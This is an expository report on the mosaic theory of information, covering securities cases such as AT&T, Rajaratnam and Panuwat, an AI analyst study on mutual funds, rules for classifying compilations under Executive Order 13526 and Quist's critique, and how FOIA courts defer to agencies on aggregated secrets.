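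The court was right that officers cannot choose every word with perfect precision, but it was less convincing about the trading. Experienced investors bought within hours of the meetings, probably because of something they had heard or seen. Still, the Second Circuit had already held in *Bausch & Lomb* that a jump in the share price cannot settle the matter alone.

### What analysts learned after the ruling

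If the ruling made officers freer to speak in private, analysts' reports should have become more informative. Ali and colleagues tested this on 3,172 US stocks over 505 trading days, from a year before the decision to a year after it. They measured how much more share prices moved, up or down, around the publication of an analyst's forecast or recommendation than on other days. They excluded reports published within two days after a company's own announcement, because the announcement might have moved the price.

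To compare calm and volatile shares, they measured each return in units of that share's standard deviation, roughly its typical daily swing. For each day they then estimated, across all the stocks:

|return| = α + β × report

Here "report" is 1 if an analyst published within one day before or after and 0 otherwise, so β is the extra movement associated with a report. The average β rose from 0.053 before the ruling to 0.076 after it, a statistically significant increase of over 40%. The movement on other days, α, did not change significantly, so the increase was not simply part of a general rise in volatility.

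The effect is small in dollar terms. For a $40 share that typically moves 2% a day, the extra movement around a report rises from about 4 cents to about 6 cents. But this is an average over a very large number of reports, most of which presumably did not draw on a private conversation.

The rest of the evidence mostly supports the same conclusion. Foreign companies whose shares trade in the United States as depositary receipts are exempt from Regulation FD, and reports about them did not become more informative. The effect also did not appear in tests that moved the date of the ruling six months earlier or later. It was stronger for reports that followed investor days, when managers mingle with analysts, and for analysts who tended to favour the company. After the ruling, the average analyst also covered more companies, as one would expect if each company took less work to cover.

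None of this shows what anyone said, because companies keep no public record of these meetings. The researchers surveyed lawyers who advise companies on Regulation FD to find out whether officers had become more candid or were only communicating more implicitly. The lawyers thought implicit communication was the more likely explanation. They knew what they had advised, but they had not attended the meetings.

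### AT&T and the twenty telephone calls

The SEC's next big court case, against AT&T, was about sales figures. In early 2016 the company was selling fewer smartphones than analysts expected, and its quarterly revenue was going to fall short of their average forecast. According to the SEC, three investor relations executives phoned analysts at about 20 firms and gave them internal figures on phone sales and upgrades. The analysts cut their forecasts, and the average forecast fell to just below the revenue AT&T then reported.

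The SEC sued in March 2021. Hogan Lovells (2021) thought that AT&T's decision to fight might bring out more of the facts than the usual settlement. AT&T argued that it had already told the public that fewer customers were replacing their phones, and that it made little profit on phone sales anyway. In September 2022 the judge declined to rule for either side without a trial. That December AT&T agreed to pay $6.25 million, a record for Regulation FD, and the executives agreed to pay $25,000 each. None of them admitted or denied the allegations.

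Goldman had used warmer words to describe a business whose outlook was already public. AT&T's executives allegedly chose analysts whose forecasts were too high and gave them unpublished figures for the current quarter. A company might argue that a single upgrade rate is inconsequential if it comes up in reply to an analyst's question, but that argument is much harder to make when the company phones twenty firms to share it.

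### The 2026 proposal on half-yearly reports

In May 2026 the SEC proposed to let public companies file reports every six months instead of every three, according to Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026). Regulation FD would stay as it is, according to Covington's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026), and companies could still publish quarterly earnings. Officers would still find it harder to talk to analysts. The law firm SRFC points out that longer gaps between reports may leave companies holding more material nonpublic information. An officer who told an analyst that the company was "still comfortable with our forecast" would reveal more in the fifth month after the last report than in the second.

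### Rajaratnam's defence

Regulation FD binds companies, but investors who receive material non-public information from them are still subject to insider trading law. The best-known attempt to use the mosaic doctrine as a defence against an insider trading charge failed. Raj Rajaratnam ran the Galleon Group, a New York hedge fund company with a large research staff. At his trial in 2011, his lawyers showed the jury news stories and analysts' reports that could have led Galleon to make the same trades.

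Prosecutors had recordings of Rajaratnam's telephone calls. In one from October 2008, he told a colleague that a director of Goldman Sachs had said the bank would lose $2 a share, when Wall Street expected it to earn $2.50. That information was significant on its own, without being combined with anything else. The jury convicted him on all 14 counts, the judge sentenced him to 11 years in prison, and the appeals court upheld the conviction.

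Good research around a tip does not make the trade lawful. Under Rule 10b5-1, which the SEC adopted together with Regulation FD, a person trades "on the basis of" inside information if they are aware of it when they trade, with exceptions such as trades planned before they learned it. The judge told Rajaratnam's jury to apply a slightly less strict test, under which the tip had to be a factor in the decision to trade, however small. Even under that test, a fund with 50 pages of honest analysis and one leaked earnings figure can still be liable if the figure played any part in its decision.

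### Is the doctrine dying?

Davidowitz concluded in 2014 that analysts should give up the practice, arguing that piecing together fragments from company insiders is itself illegal tipping under *Dirks* and that courts were widening what they treat as material. Rajaratnam, the Goldman director Rajat Gupta and the fund manager Doug Whitman all tried the mosaic defence before juries and lost. Davidowitz also cites the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin's example of the clothing chain Gap, where one shop's sales are immaterial but the combined figures from enough shops are closer to material information.

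Morrical replies that Rajaratnam probably lost because he had received material information, and that the SEC's staff still recognises the doctrine in interpretation 101.03. This is the better reading of the trials, because a jury can reject a defendant's claim that his information was immaterial without making it illegal to trade on immaterial information.

The Gap example is harder, because an analyst who gets confidential sales figures from each of 400 managers has arguably received one material fact in pieces. But a rule that judged every collection of information by what it reveals as a whole would bring the test for classifying national security information into securities law and discourage research.

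Some commentators also cite *SEC v. Steffes* as a sign of the doctrine's decline. Employees of a Florida railway had noticed, among other things, unusual tours of the rail yard by people in business clothes. The SEC alleged that they worked out the company was for sale and that they and their relatives traded on it. A jury cleared them in 2014. Morrical thinks the case has little bearing on analysts, since the employees had only inside information and no professional research to combine it with.

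### Data that investors buy

Funds now buy many of their pieces of information, such as card spending records or satellite photographs of car parks, and cannot easily tell where the seller got them. App Annie sold estimates of how often people downloaded and used mobile apps, and how much the apps earned. App companies gave it their confidential figures on the understanding that it would use them only in a statistical model, after aggregating and anonymising them.

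According to the SEC, from 2014 to 2018 App Annie's staff used individual companies' real figures to correct the model's estimates before the estimates were sold to trading firms. The SEC also said App Annie assured those firms that it had the companies' consent and proper controls. In September 2021 App Annie and its former chief executive together agreed to pay more than $10 million, without admitting or denying the findings.

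The unaltered product was a mosaic that a fund could have traded on. The altered version concealed confidential figures in what looked like an estimate. The SEC treated the trading firms as victims of the deception and did not charge them. A firm that receives unusually accurate estimates still has reason to ask the seller how they were made, because it would be in a weaker position if it suspected the truth and kept buying.

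### Panuwat and the other company's shares

Matthew Panuwat was an executive at Medivation, a drug company. In August 2016 he learned that Pfizer was about to buy Medivation, and within minutes he bought options on shares in Incyte, another mid-sized drug company. He expected the deal to raise the share prices of similar companies. The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider “Shadow” Theory of Insider Trading* reports that Incyte's shares rose 8% when Medivation announced the deal, and that Panuwat made more than $100,000.

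Panuwat had no confidential information from Incyte and had inferred the link between the two companies himself. The SEC replied that the information he started from was confidential, and that it was material to Incyte's investors because the two companies belonged to the same small part of the industry. In April 2024 a jury agreed after little more than two hours. The judge later refused a new trial and imposed a penalty of $321,197.40, about three times the profit, though Freshfields notes that the judge did not bar Panuwat from serving as a company officer or director.

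Panuwat's duty to Medivation is the weak point. Proskauer gives three grounds on which the jury could find that he had breached a duty: the company's trading policy, a confidentiality agreement he had signed, and the general duty of an employee entrusted with secrets. The policy banned the use of inside information to trade in "another publicly-traded company, including" significant partners, suppliers and competitors. Panuwat argues that the policy covers only the kinds of company it names and that Incyte, which made different drugs for different cancers, is not one of them.

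The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard Panuwat's appeal on 11 June 2026. Akin Gump's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026) reports that one judge called the SEC's reading of the policy a "stretch" and another doubted that Panuwat's extra evidence about it would have helped him. The law firm expects him to win a new trial at most. Law360's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Panuwat* listed no ruling by the end of July.

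Critics of the verdict fear that it will stop people who know an industry well from trading in it. The danger for analysts is narrower. In the former analyst's hypothetical case about the project in China, *Panuwat* makes it harder to argue that the corrected interest estimate was harmless because it mattered little to the large company's own shareholders. But unlike Panuwat, the analyst was not an employee and had signed nothing, so the SEC would still have to prove that someone breached a duty.

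### An AI analyst with public data

A fund can avoid all these problems by using only public information, and doing so may be very profitable. In *The Shadow Price of “Public” Information*, deHaan, Lee and colleagues (2025) built an "AI analyst" to measure how much US mutual fund managers were missing. It used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. CXO Advisory's *“Hire” an AI Analyst?* (2025) explains that the researchers retrained it every year on a growing set of past data, with 170 variables. Each quarter the AI analyst took a fund's actual portfolio and changed some of the holdings.

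The changes would have earned the average fund an extra $17.1 million a quarter in the period up to 2020, compared with average fees of $3.6 million. Walsh (2025) reports that the researchers were suspicious of this result and spent a year looking for mistakes, but found none.

They read the $17.1 million as a minimum estimate of what it would have cost managers to process more public information. If managers could have earned that much by hiring more analysts and buying better technology, and chose not to, the cost must have been at least as high. This assumes that managers pursue every profitable improvement, but most of the gain would have gone to the fund's investors, while managers are paid in fees, so some may not have tried very hard.

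The gains are also hypothetical. The simulation starts in 1990, about a decade before the random forest method existed in its modern form, so managers in the early years could not have used this model. Funds also could not all earn such returns at once, because their trades would move prices and use up the advantage.

A fund could lawfully have made all of these trades, since all the inputs were public. An AI system that also reads purchased data or notes of private meetings needs the same checks as a human analyst, and its users may find it harder to show which information led to a trade. The law lets company officers share details that mean nothing to a reasonable investor, but fewer details will be safe to share if ordinary investors start using software that can interpret them.

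## How an official decides whether a compilation is secret

Suppose a naval shipyard keeps an unclassified delivery note for every part that arrives. An engineer copies two years of notes into one spreadsheet and sees that every submarine of one class has needed the same pump replaced within months of going to sea. None of the notes mentions a fault, but together they suggest one, and a faulty pump can make a submarine easier to hear. An investment analyst with such a spreadsheet would ask where the notes came from, but the engineer has to ask what the spreadsheet reveals and who may decide that it is secret.

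### What section 1.7(e) requires

Section 1.7(e) of Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify a compilation if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the order's ordinary standards for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, publishes the order and oversees how agencies apply it.

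The spreadsheet associates a class of submarine with a part that keeps failing. If one of the notes had read "replaces faulty pump, third this year", that note would have revealed the fault by itself, and the right step would have been to classify the note. If the spreadsheet showed only that the shipyard receives a lot of pumps, it would contain no association to protect, however many rows it had.

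The ordinary standards require that the government control the information, that an official be able to describe the damage, and that the information fall into one of eight categories, such as military plans, intelligence sources, or the vulnerabilities of systems and installations. Officials may not classify anything to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment, so the shipyard could not use the rule to conceal a bad contract with the pump's maker. If they have significant doubt about whether something needs classifying, they must leave it unclassified, but the order gives nobody a right to enforce this in court.

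### Who makes the decision

The engineer cannot classify the spreadsheet alone. Only the President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials authorized in writing may classify something for the first time. Everyone else who marks documents does so *derivatively*, by applying a decision that one of these officials has already made. They usually find that decision in a security classification guide, which lists what is secret about a particular project, at what level and for how long.

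The binding rules for applying the order are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classified National Security Information* (2010). If a guide already covers what the compilation reveals, for example with the entry "pump failures on this class: Secret", the engineer marks the spreadsheet derivatively. If the spreadsheet reveals something new that may need classifying, the engineer must refer it to an original classification authority. The agency has 30 days to decide, and until it does, the engineer must protect the spreadsheet as if it were classified.

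This process depends on someone noticing what the items reveal together. An engineer who sees only a list of pumps will not refer the spreadsheet for review, and may email it to a supplier.

### Damage, reason and marking

The official then has to forecast the damage. The Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) gives some guidance on the level: Confidential for a loss of capability that stops at least one primary function, Secret for one that stops a significant proportion of them, and Top Secret for a catastrophic loss. If the pump would let an enemy track a whole class of submarines, Secret seems about right, but another official could reasonably choose Top Secret.

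Federal regulations do not require the official to write down the damage when making the decision, but the official must be able to do so later if someone challenges the decision or asks for the record. The Defense Department is stricter about its classification guides, in which each classified entry must briefly state why the information is valuable, what damage disclosure would do, and how people may discuss the subject without revealing anything classified.

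On the document itself, the official marks the level, their own name and position, a date or event for declassification (normally within ten years, and at most 25 for most subjects) and a reason. The reason can be as brief as "1.4(g)", the code for vulnerabilities and capabilities. Readers of the spreadsheet would learn what kind of secret it contains, but not which association made it secret. If the engineer marked the spreadsheet derivatively, it would carry only a reference to the guide.

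Compilations also fit badly into the normal marking system. Each paragraph of a classified document carries its own symbol, from (U) for unclassified to (TS) for Top Secret, and the highest symbol sets the marking for the whole. In the spreadsheet, every row would be (U) but the whole would be Secret. The Defense Department has separate instructions for marking such documents. They are needed because a colleague who copies ten rows has to know whether those ten are still unclassified.

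### What the Defense Department's guides add

The department's manual requires officials to settle such questions in advance by listing classified compilations in the guide, in enough detail that its users know what is classified, at what level and for how long. The manual does not allow entries such as "Unclassified to Secret". Officials should also avoid classifying data merely because a lot of it is in one place, unless they can explain the damage.

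Section 1.7(e) of the order defines a compilation as a collection of unclassified items, but the manual also lets officials raise the classification level of a collection of classified items, so that several Confidential items can together become Secret.

Officials deciding what to put in a classification guide work through a long list of questions. These include whether a project has revealing links to particular companies, people or public information, whether classification could protect the information, and for how long. Officials cannot classify an ordinary commercial part, such as a common circuit that controls radio frequencies, but they may classify the fact that a particular project uses it. The use of lithium in the hydrogen bomb was a secret of this kind.

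The guides are themselves compilations, and even an unclassified guide is not for public release. A list of everything the Navy considers sensitive about a submarine would show a foreign intelligence service where to look. Agencies may protect such a guide as controlled unclassified information (CUI), a category for sensitive but unclassified material.

### Whom the order binds

The order's penalties apply to government employees and to contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees. They range from a reprimand to dismissal or loss of access to classified information. Officials can also incur them by classifying something they should have left unclassified.

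The order covers only government information, so it usually does not apply to a private person who compiles public facts. For example, no official could classify a blog post by a retired teacher who worked out the pump problem from local newspaper reports about submarines returning early to port.

The teacher's position would be different if a defence grant had paid for the research, or if the subject were nuclear weapons, where the law on Restricted Data applies. The espionage laws are separate from the order and do bind private people. But the judge in one espionage trial told the jury that information does not relate to the national defence if the public can lawfully get it and the government has made no effort to guard it. An appeals court approved those instructions in 1978, and Quist (1991) quotes them in *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a report for the Energy Department.

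### How the rule developed

Arvin Quist was the classification officer at K-25, a uranium enrichment site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. He later turned his report, *Classification of Compilations of Information*, into a book chapter of the same name, which traces how the rule for classifying compilations took shape.

President Carter's order of 1978 barred officials from classifying a reference to a classified document if the reference disclosed nothing classified, so a list of harmless report titles would presumably have stayed unclassified. President Reagan's order of 1982 required officials to consider the damage from disclosing information "either by itself or in the context of other information". The words about context were new, and some classifiers took them as permission to classify compilations. The Defense Department's regulation of August 1982 allowed compilations to be classified "in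 unusual circumstances", if the combination provided an "added factor". Quist thought the new words in Reagan's order referred only to associations, which officials had long been able to classify.

President Bush's 2003 order contained the same test as today's section 1.7(e). In July 2008 the Navy told its classifiers to consider compilations whenever they updated their guides, because its networks held so much data. The Federation of American Scientists, which published the Navy's instructions, called classification by compilation disputed and open to misuse, since it involves even more subjective judgement than ordinary classification. The quantity of data was a poor reason by itself, a point also found in the Defense Department's present manual. Civilian agencies have the rule too, and NASA's version, reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 1203.302*, is almost identical to the order.

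### Quist's case against classifying compilations

Quist distinguished between compilations made by copying and those that require expert judgement. A clerk can draw up a table of road distances between towns, or an alphabetical list of residents, without adding any new information. An expert who compiles a handbook of chemical data decides which measurements to trust, and that judgement is new information. Quist argued that officials should never classify a clerk's compilation of unclassified items, but may classify an expert's if what the expert added is secret or becomes secret when combined with the rest.

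Suppose 200 published papers describe ways to make an alloy, and a government metallurgist marks the nine that work. The papers are still public. An official may classify the metallurgist's choice of nine, but not a list of all 200 titles.

The argument rests on what Energy Department classifiers call the keystone principle, which is that nobody may divide a secret so that every part is unclassified. Quist compared this to cutting a classified photograph into a jigsaw puzzle. At least one piece has to stay classified, or anyone who collected the pieces could put the picture back together. So if every piece really is unclassified, the assembled picture cannot be secret. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear programme before the Energy Department existed, had reached the same view in a 1958 bulletin: "A compilation of unclassified information is unclassified."

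Quist argued that when harmless items turn out to reveal a secret together, somebody earlier failed to classify an item that should have been classified. The remedy is to correct the guide and classify that item. In the shipyard's case, this would mean classifying the delivery notes for the pump, or at least the line on each that names the submarine.

To avoid such mistakes, Quist would have the classifier assume that every reader is an expert who knows all the related information already released. A note about a pump replacement looks trivial to a clerk, but a foreign submarine designer who has read every earlier note may see that it is the seventh such replacement on seven boats.

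Quist had two practical reasons for this. Classification is expensive, and the money is wasted if an adversary can assemble the same collection without spying. Classification also depends on people taking it seriously, and they are less likely to do so when they see a Secret stamp on a list of things they can look up.

Under the rule, officials would classify the items instead of the collection, so the government would not necessarily become more open. The shipyard might have to classify hundreds of delivery notes to protect one inference, and the people who unload pumps would then need security clearances. Section 1.7(e) leaves the notes unclassified and restricts only the spreadsheet, which takes far less work but gives no protection against someone who collects the notes.

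Quist's practical argument also depends on unclassified information being available to an adversary, and often it isn't. The shipyard's notes may never have left its filing cabinets, and the Defense Department requires a separate review before it releases even declassified information to the public. Quist is right that classifying the spreadsheet protects almost nothing if the shipyard has put the notes online, but if they are on paper in six different offices, a foreign agent would have trouble collecting them, and classifying the spreadsheet gives some protection.

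#### Compilations that take a lot of work

Quist considered an exception for compilations that take substantial effort to produce. Officials sometimes classify scientific data that an adversary could produce by routine methods, because the adversary must then spend time and money producing it. During the Manhattan Project, 15 person-years of work was a guideline for substantial effort. Perhaps a compilation that took 15 person-years should be secret for the same reason.

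Quist rejected this because the rule for scientific data concerns work that needs expertise, while a clerk can make a plain compilation. He also pointed to commercial law, where most American courts did not count the labour of collecting facts toward copyright in a compilation, and a combination of well-known industrial methods was a trade secret only if something about the combination was new.

These comparisons are not very persuasive. Copyright law decides whom to reward, while classification is meant to deny something to an enemy, and saving an enemy 15 years of clerical work helps that enemy. A better reason to reject the exception is that its value depends on collection being slow. A computer may now compile in an afternoon a list that took a team of clerks years in 1945, and classifying that list would barely slow an adversary down.

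### Energy and defence practice

In Quist's time, Energy Department guides contained the keystone principle, so the department's classifiers looked for the item that revealed the secret. The Defense Department left the items unclassified and classified the collection. For example, it classified lists of the unclassified titles of research projects, on the grounds that a full list showed the direction of its research. Quist thought it should have classified the revealing titles instead. The dispute over these lists later reached the courts.

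Quist suspected that the difference came partly from how the departments marked their documents. Defense Department classifiers marked each paragraph separately, so they could easily miss what two harmless paragraphs revealed together. They then needed a rule on compilations to correct the mistake. The Energy Department did not mark individual paragraphs in documents about nuclear weapons, because it held that nobody can judge a paragraph without the ones around it. Quist admitted that this explanation was oversimplified.

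Neither side was entirely consistent. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission told a contractor to give Top Secret protection to files of Secret documents if someone could calculate Top Secret information from them. Quist considered this advice improper. In 1956 a Defense Department committee of a former assistant secretary and four retired senior officers criticised the department for classifying compilations, calling it an "attempt to do the impossible" because the information was already public.

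Section 1.7(e) is partly a compromise. It requires a compilation to reveal an additional association, and Quist accepted that officials may classify associations. But the energy approach also requires them to classify some item that points to the association, while Section 1.7(e) applies only when none of those items is classified.

### Five hundred missile silos

In *Classification of Compilations of Information*, Quist repeats a puzzle that another classification specialist published in 1982. The location of one missile silo is unclassified, but the locations of all 500 are classified. The puzzle is whether the locations of 23 silos, or of 499, should be classified.

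The order does not set a number, so an official must first decide what the list is supposed to reveal. Three plausible answers lead to very different results.

| What the list might reveal | 23 silos | 499 silos | All 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the silos are spaced | Yes, if they are neighbours | Yes | Yes |
| How many silos there are | No | Only that there are at least 499 | Yes, if the list is known to be complete |
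| Where to aim | 4.6% of the targets | 99.8% of the targets | All the targets |

If the secret is the spacing between silos, a list of 23 neighbouring silos may reveal it, while a list of 23 scattered across several states may be harmless. If the secret is the total number, even a list of all 500 locations does not reveal it unless the reader knows the list is complete. This weakens Quist's claim that a clerk adds nothing, since the list's completeness is a fact that appears in none of the items. Quist's rule does allow for "contextual information", which could include that fact. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance, which Quist quotes with approval, the completeness of a compilation may itself be classified.

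The obvious danger is that an enemy would know where to aim, and section 1.7(e) is least helpful in judging it. Each location is already in one of the items, so a longer list reveals more targets without clearly revealing a new association. An official could argue that the full list shows how much of the force a single attack could destroy, but any list shows this to some extent, so the argument doesn't determine which lists should be secret.

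Choosing an arbitrary number doesn't work either. If lists of up to 23 silos were unclassified, 22 lists would be enough to cover all 500. The Atomic Energy Commission had faced this problem with production and shipping records, which each showed only a small quantity but together could reveal the total. In 1959 it decided to classify so many of the records that nobody could work out the total from the rest. For the silos, this could mean always keeping the same 100 locations secret, so that nobody could collect more than 400. That wouldn't work if those 100 silos were visible from a public road.

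Quist found an example in guides on secure communications equipment. Individual inventory reports were unclassified, but a "substantially complete" list of the equipment at one site was classified. Quist asked whether "substantially complete" meant 75%, 85%, 95% or 99%. Anyone applying the guide had to choose, and so made an original classification decision without the authority to make one. The current manual addresses this complaint by requiring specific guidance, but officials still have to choose a percentage they can defend.

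### Sixty Confidential items and fifty more

Quist also asked whether many items at one classification level could together warrant the next level. Because the three levels correspond to increasing damage, Quist assigned illustrative values to the damage from disclosing one item at each level: 1 for Confidential, 100 for Secret and 10,000 for Top Secret. On this scale, disclosing 100 different Confidential items does as much damage as disclosing one Secret item, so a document that contains all 100 should be classified Secret.

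The items have to be different. If 100 codes all open the same computer system, losing all of them is hardly worse than losing one.

Suppose one report contains 60 Confidential items and another contains 50 different ones. Each report is Confidential because it has fewer than 100 items, but together they contain 110 and should be Secret. Some Energy Department staff have an L clearance, which lets them see Confidential but not Secret information about nuclear weapons. They need a Q clearance to see the Secret information. Someone with an L clearance could properly borrow the first report on Monday and the second on Tuesday, and would then have information that requires a Q clearance. Quist wondered whether the security office should apply for a Q clearance for that person or report whoever lent the second report.

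The calculation also requires somebody to compare the reports. If 15 of the items appear in both, there are only 95 different ones and the pair is Confidential again. A security office would have to keep a running total of what each employee had read. Quist concluded that the rule was sound in theory but probably unworkable. The Defense Department's manual does let officials raise the level of a combination, but it has them name the combinations in the guide, which avoids some of the difficulty because nobody needs to count.

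### Do zeros add up to zero?

Quist used the same scale to make another argument against classifying compilations of unclassified items. An unclassified item does no damage, so its value is 0. Any number of zeros add up to 0, so the compilation should be unclassified.

This is correct only if damage is additive, meaning that two disclosures together do as much damage as the sum of each alone, and often they don't. Suppose a safe has a six-digit code, and the two halves are on separate slips of paper. A thief who finds one slip still has a thousand codes to try, which may take longer than the guard's round, but a thief who finds both can open the safe at once. Each slip alone does almost no damage, so the damage from both is much more than the sum. In Quist's own example of the 100 codes, the total is much less than the sum.

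Quist's assumption about expert readers can rescue part of the argument. If the classifier judges each item by what it adds to everything already released, then

total damage = damage from item 1 + damage from item 2, given item 1 + damage from item 3, given items 1 and 2, and so on.

This sum is always right because each step counts only the extra damage. Once the first slip is public, releasing the second would do as much damage as releasing the whole code, so a careful classifier would withhold it. If no item adds anything to what is already public, the whole collection does no damage, as Quist claimed.

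The argument can still fail in practice. Two offices may release the two slips on the same day, each unaware of the other. An item may also do some damage, but too little to justify classifying it. If each silo location adds 0.3 on Quist's scale, which is below 1, an official could release any one of them and then release the next by the same reasoning. But four locations add up to 1.2, which is Confidential, and 334 add up to just over 100, which is Secret. All 500 add up to 150. On these invented figures, a list of 23 would be Confidential.

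Quist acknowledged in a footnote that a further problem arises if officials also weigh the benefits of disclosure, because the benefits may overlap while the risks add up. Suppose ten reports each carry a risk of 1, and any one of them would give researchers the same benefit, worth 3. An official who considers the reports one at a time would release all ten, for a total risk of 10 and a total benefit of 3.

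So the arithmetic does not show that compilations can never be secret. Quist's remaining argument is the practical one that classifying a collection is pointless if an adversary can easily get the items. An official has to check whether that is true in each case, and the argument gets stronger as collecting becomes easier.

### AI systems as compilers

An AI system that has read everything an agency has released is quite close to the expert reader Quist told classifiers to imagine. One of the questions about vulnerabilities in the Defense Department's manual is whether a capability is "susceptible to data aggregation from artificial intelligence", but the manual does not explain how officials should find out.

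ISOO (2026) issued its guidance on AI, Notice 2026-01, on 30 March. Under it, agency staff may not enter classified information or CUI into an AI system connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to any other environment without the necessary approval or protection. Agencies should consult their information technology, security and classification staff before allowing such information on any AI system, and should also update their policies.

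The notice describes three types of system to help with those discussions. An *open* system takes in new information and may change as a result, like a chatbot that learns from its users. A *closed* system stays as the agency installed it unless someone deliberately changes it. An *asymmetric* system takes in outside information, such as web pages, but does not pass on what its users enter.

The notice covers classified information and CUI that staff put into a system, but does not mention compilations. Suppose the engineer gives 300 delivery notes to a public chatbot and asks for a summary. The notice forbids this if the notes are CUI, but not if they are ordinary unclassified records, even if the chatbot replies that one class of submarine seems to have a faulty pump. An asymmetric system could produce the same answer inside the agency by combining a few notes with newspaper reports from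 the web.

The older rules cover part of this. If the engineer realises that the reply reveals something new and possibly secret, they must protect it and refer it to an original classification authority, as with the spreadsheet. By then, though, the notes and the reply may both be on a company's servers. An engineer who wanted only a parts list may also not read the reply closely enough to notice the problem.

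Automatic marking might also miss a secret compilation. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, if a database cannot determine the correct marking for a query's answer, the answer should by default carry the highest level of anything in the database, along with a warning. That rule is cautious when some of the records are Secret, but in a database of unclassified delivery notes the highest level is Unclassified, so the answer about the pump would be marked Unclassified.

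## How courts test the claim that harmless pieces add up to a secret

An official who classifies a compilation has to predict the damage from disclosing it, and usually nobody outside the government checks that prediction. The main exception is a FOIA lawsuit, in which an agency has refused a request for a record and a federal judge has to decide whether a seemingly harmless document could reveal a secret to someone who combines it with other information.

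Suppose a reporter asks an air base for its monthly laundry bills. The laundry's contract is public and sets a price of $4 per person per week, so a bill of $96,000 for four weeks means about 6,000 people live on the base. If the next bill is $64,000, about 2,000 of them have left. Anyone with the contract and the bills may learn of a deployment before the Air Force announces it. The base refuses to release the bills, and the reporter sues.

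### From the affidavit to the ruling

The text of FOIA favors the reporter by putting the burden of proof on the agency and requiring judges to decide the matter afresh. In 1973 the Supreme Court held that judges could not question a Secret classification, but Congress changed the law the next year. Judges may now read classified records privately and check whether they were properly classified.

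Judges mostly read sworn statements by agency officials, called affidavits, along with an index of the withheld records. According to a guide to the rulings published by the Department of Justice, whose lawyers defend these cases, the agency's explanation need only be logical or plausible. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many of these cases, wrote in 1980 that forecasts of harm to national security are always speculative to some extent. In 2007 it asked for little beyond "a plausible assertion that information is properly classified".

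For the laundry bills, an officer could explain that anyone who combines them with the price in the public contract can work out how many people are on the base, and that a hostile state could use this to see when a unit leaves. The reporter can contest that, perhaps by showing that the local newspaper prints the same number every month. If the officer writes only that the bills could cause harm when combined with other information, the reporter has nothing to contest, and the judge should ask for more detail.

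An agency may put the sensitive part of its explanation in a second affidavit that only the judge sees, but it must first make the public record as complete as it can. The requester's lawyers have no right to take part in this private stage. In 2009 a judge excluded a lawyer who had a security clearance, because he had no "need to know". Judges can also read the records or a sample of them, which in one case was 50 of about 1,000 documents. The D.C. Circuit treats such review as a last resort when national security is involved.

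Requesters cannot easily bring their own experts either. Courts have given little or no weight to the opinions of a former admiral, a former CIA agent, and a former ambassador who had prepared some of the disputed records. This makes some sense if only serving officials know what other pieces are in circulation, but it leaves the agency as the only witness on whether the pieces add up to a secret.

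Even when part of a record is exempt, FOIA requires the agency to release whatever it can reasonably separate from that part. The base could release the laundry's name and the payment terms, and black out the monthly amounts. The reporter could not insist on rounded amounts, because FOIA does not require an agency to create new records. The duty to separate is harder to apply to a long list in which every line is harmless on its own. As with the missile silos, the judge has to ask how many lines a reader would need to draw the dangerous conclusion.

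Agencies sometimes lose. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit held that a trial judge should not have deferred to the FBI over information more than 35 years old, when the executive order presumed declassification after 20 years. In 2018 a judge let the Defense Department withhold details of detainees' transfers from Guantanamo Bay to other countries, but not the detainees' reactions to learning they would be moved.

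### How judges came to defer

The reasoning behind this deference began outside FOIA. Victor Marchetti, a former CIA officer, had signed a secrecy agreement and planned to write about the agency. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), a federal appeals court upheld an order barring him from disclosing classified information he had learned at work. The judges reasoned that a fact may look trivial to an outsider but matter a great deal to someone who knows its context, and that courts are poorly equipped to judge its importance.

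The order rested on the secrecy agreement, though, as Haynsworth explained in *Alfred A. Knopf, Inc. v. Colby*, the sequel to the case. By then the CIA had objected to more than 300 passages in the book that Marchetti wrote with John Marks, then cut its objections to 168. The trial judge found that it had justified fewer than 30 of them. The publisher printed the book with blank spaces, and the appeals court then ruled that the trial judge had demanded too much proof.

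The mosaic metaphor came from *Halkin v. Helms*, in which Robb (1978), writing for the court, compared modern intelligence work to building a mosaic from thousands of innocuous pieces. The plaintiffs were 27 people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War and believed that the National Security Agency (NSA) had intercepted their messages. The NSA would neither admit nor deny it, and relied on the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit. The court agreed that confirming even one interception could help a foreign intelligence service work out which channels the NSA was monitoring.

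Two years later the D.C. Circuit applied the idea to FOIA in *Halperin v. CIA*, and let the agency withhold the names and fees of private lawyers it had hired. The Supreme Court followed in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). The requesters wanted to know who had carried out MKULTRA, a CIA research programme on controlling human behaviour that had included drugging people without their knowledge. The Court let the CIA withhold the researchers' names. It also let the agency withhold the names of universities and other institutions, because a well-informed reader could often deduce the researcher from the institution. The Court relied on a statute requiring the CIA's director to protect intelligence sources, and reasoned that officials who can see "the whole picture" are better placed than judges to weigh the danger.

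In *Center for National Security Studies v. Department of Justice* (2003), the government wanted to withhold the names of people it had detained after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The trial judge ordered it to release most of them. The D.C. Circuit reversed by two votes to one, accepting that a full list could show al-Qaeda how the investigation was going. The exemption at issue protects law enforcement proceedings and applies even to unclassified records, but the majority held that deference to the government depends on the danger to national security, not on which exemption the agency chooses. Judge Tatel, dissenting, thought the majority had filled gaps in the government's case with its own assumptions.

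The majority had a reasonable concern about the list. Detainees could tell their families and the newspapers about their own arrests, but a complete official list would also show terrorists which of their associates were still free. By 2003, however, the deference had lost most of its original basis. Marchetti had promised to keep quiet, and the Court in *Sims* relied on a statute about intelligence sources. The requesters in 2003 had made no promise of secrecy and were asking for the identities of people the government had detained.

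### Four cases about lists

Lists are the simplest compilations, and cases about them show more clearly what an agency has to prove.

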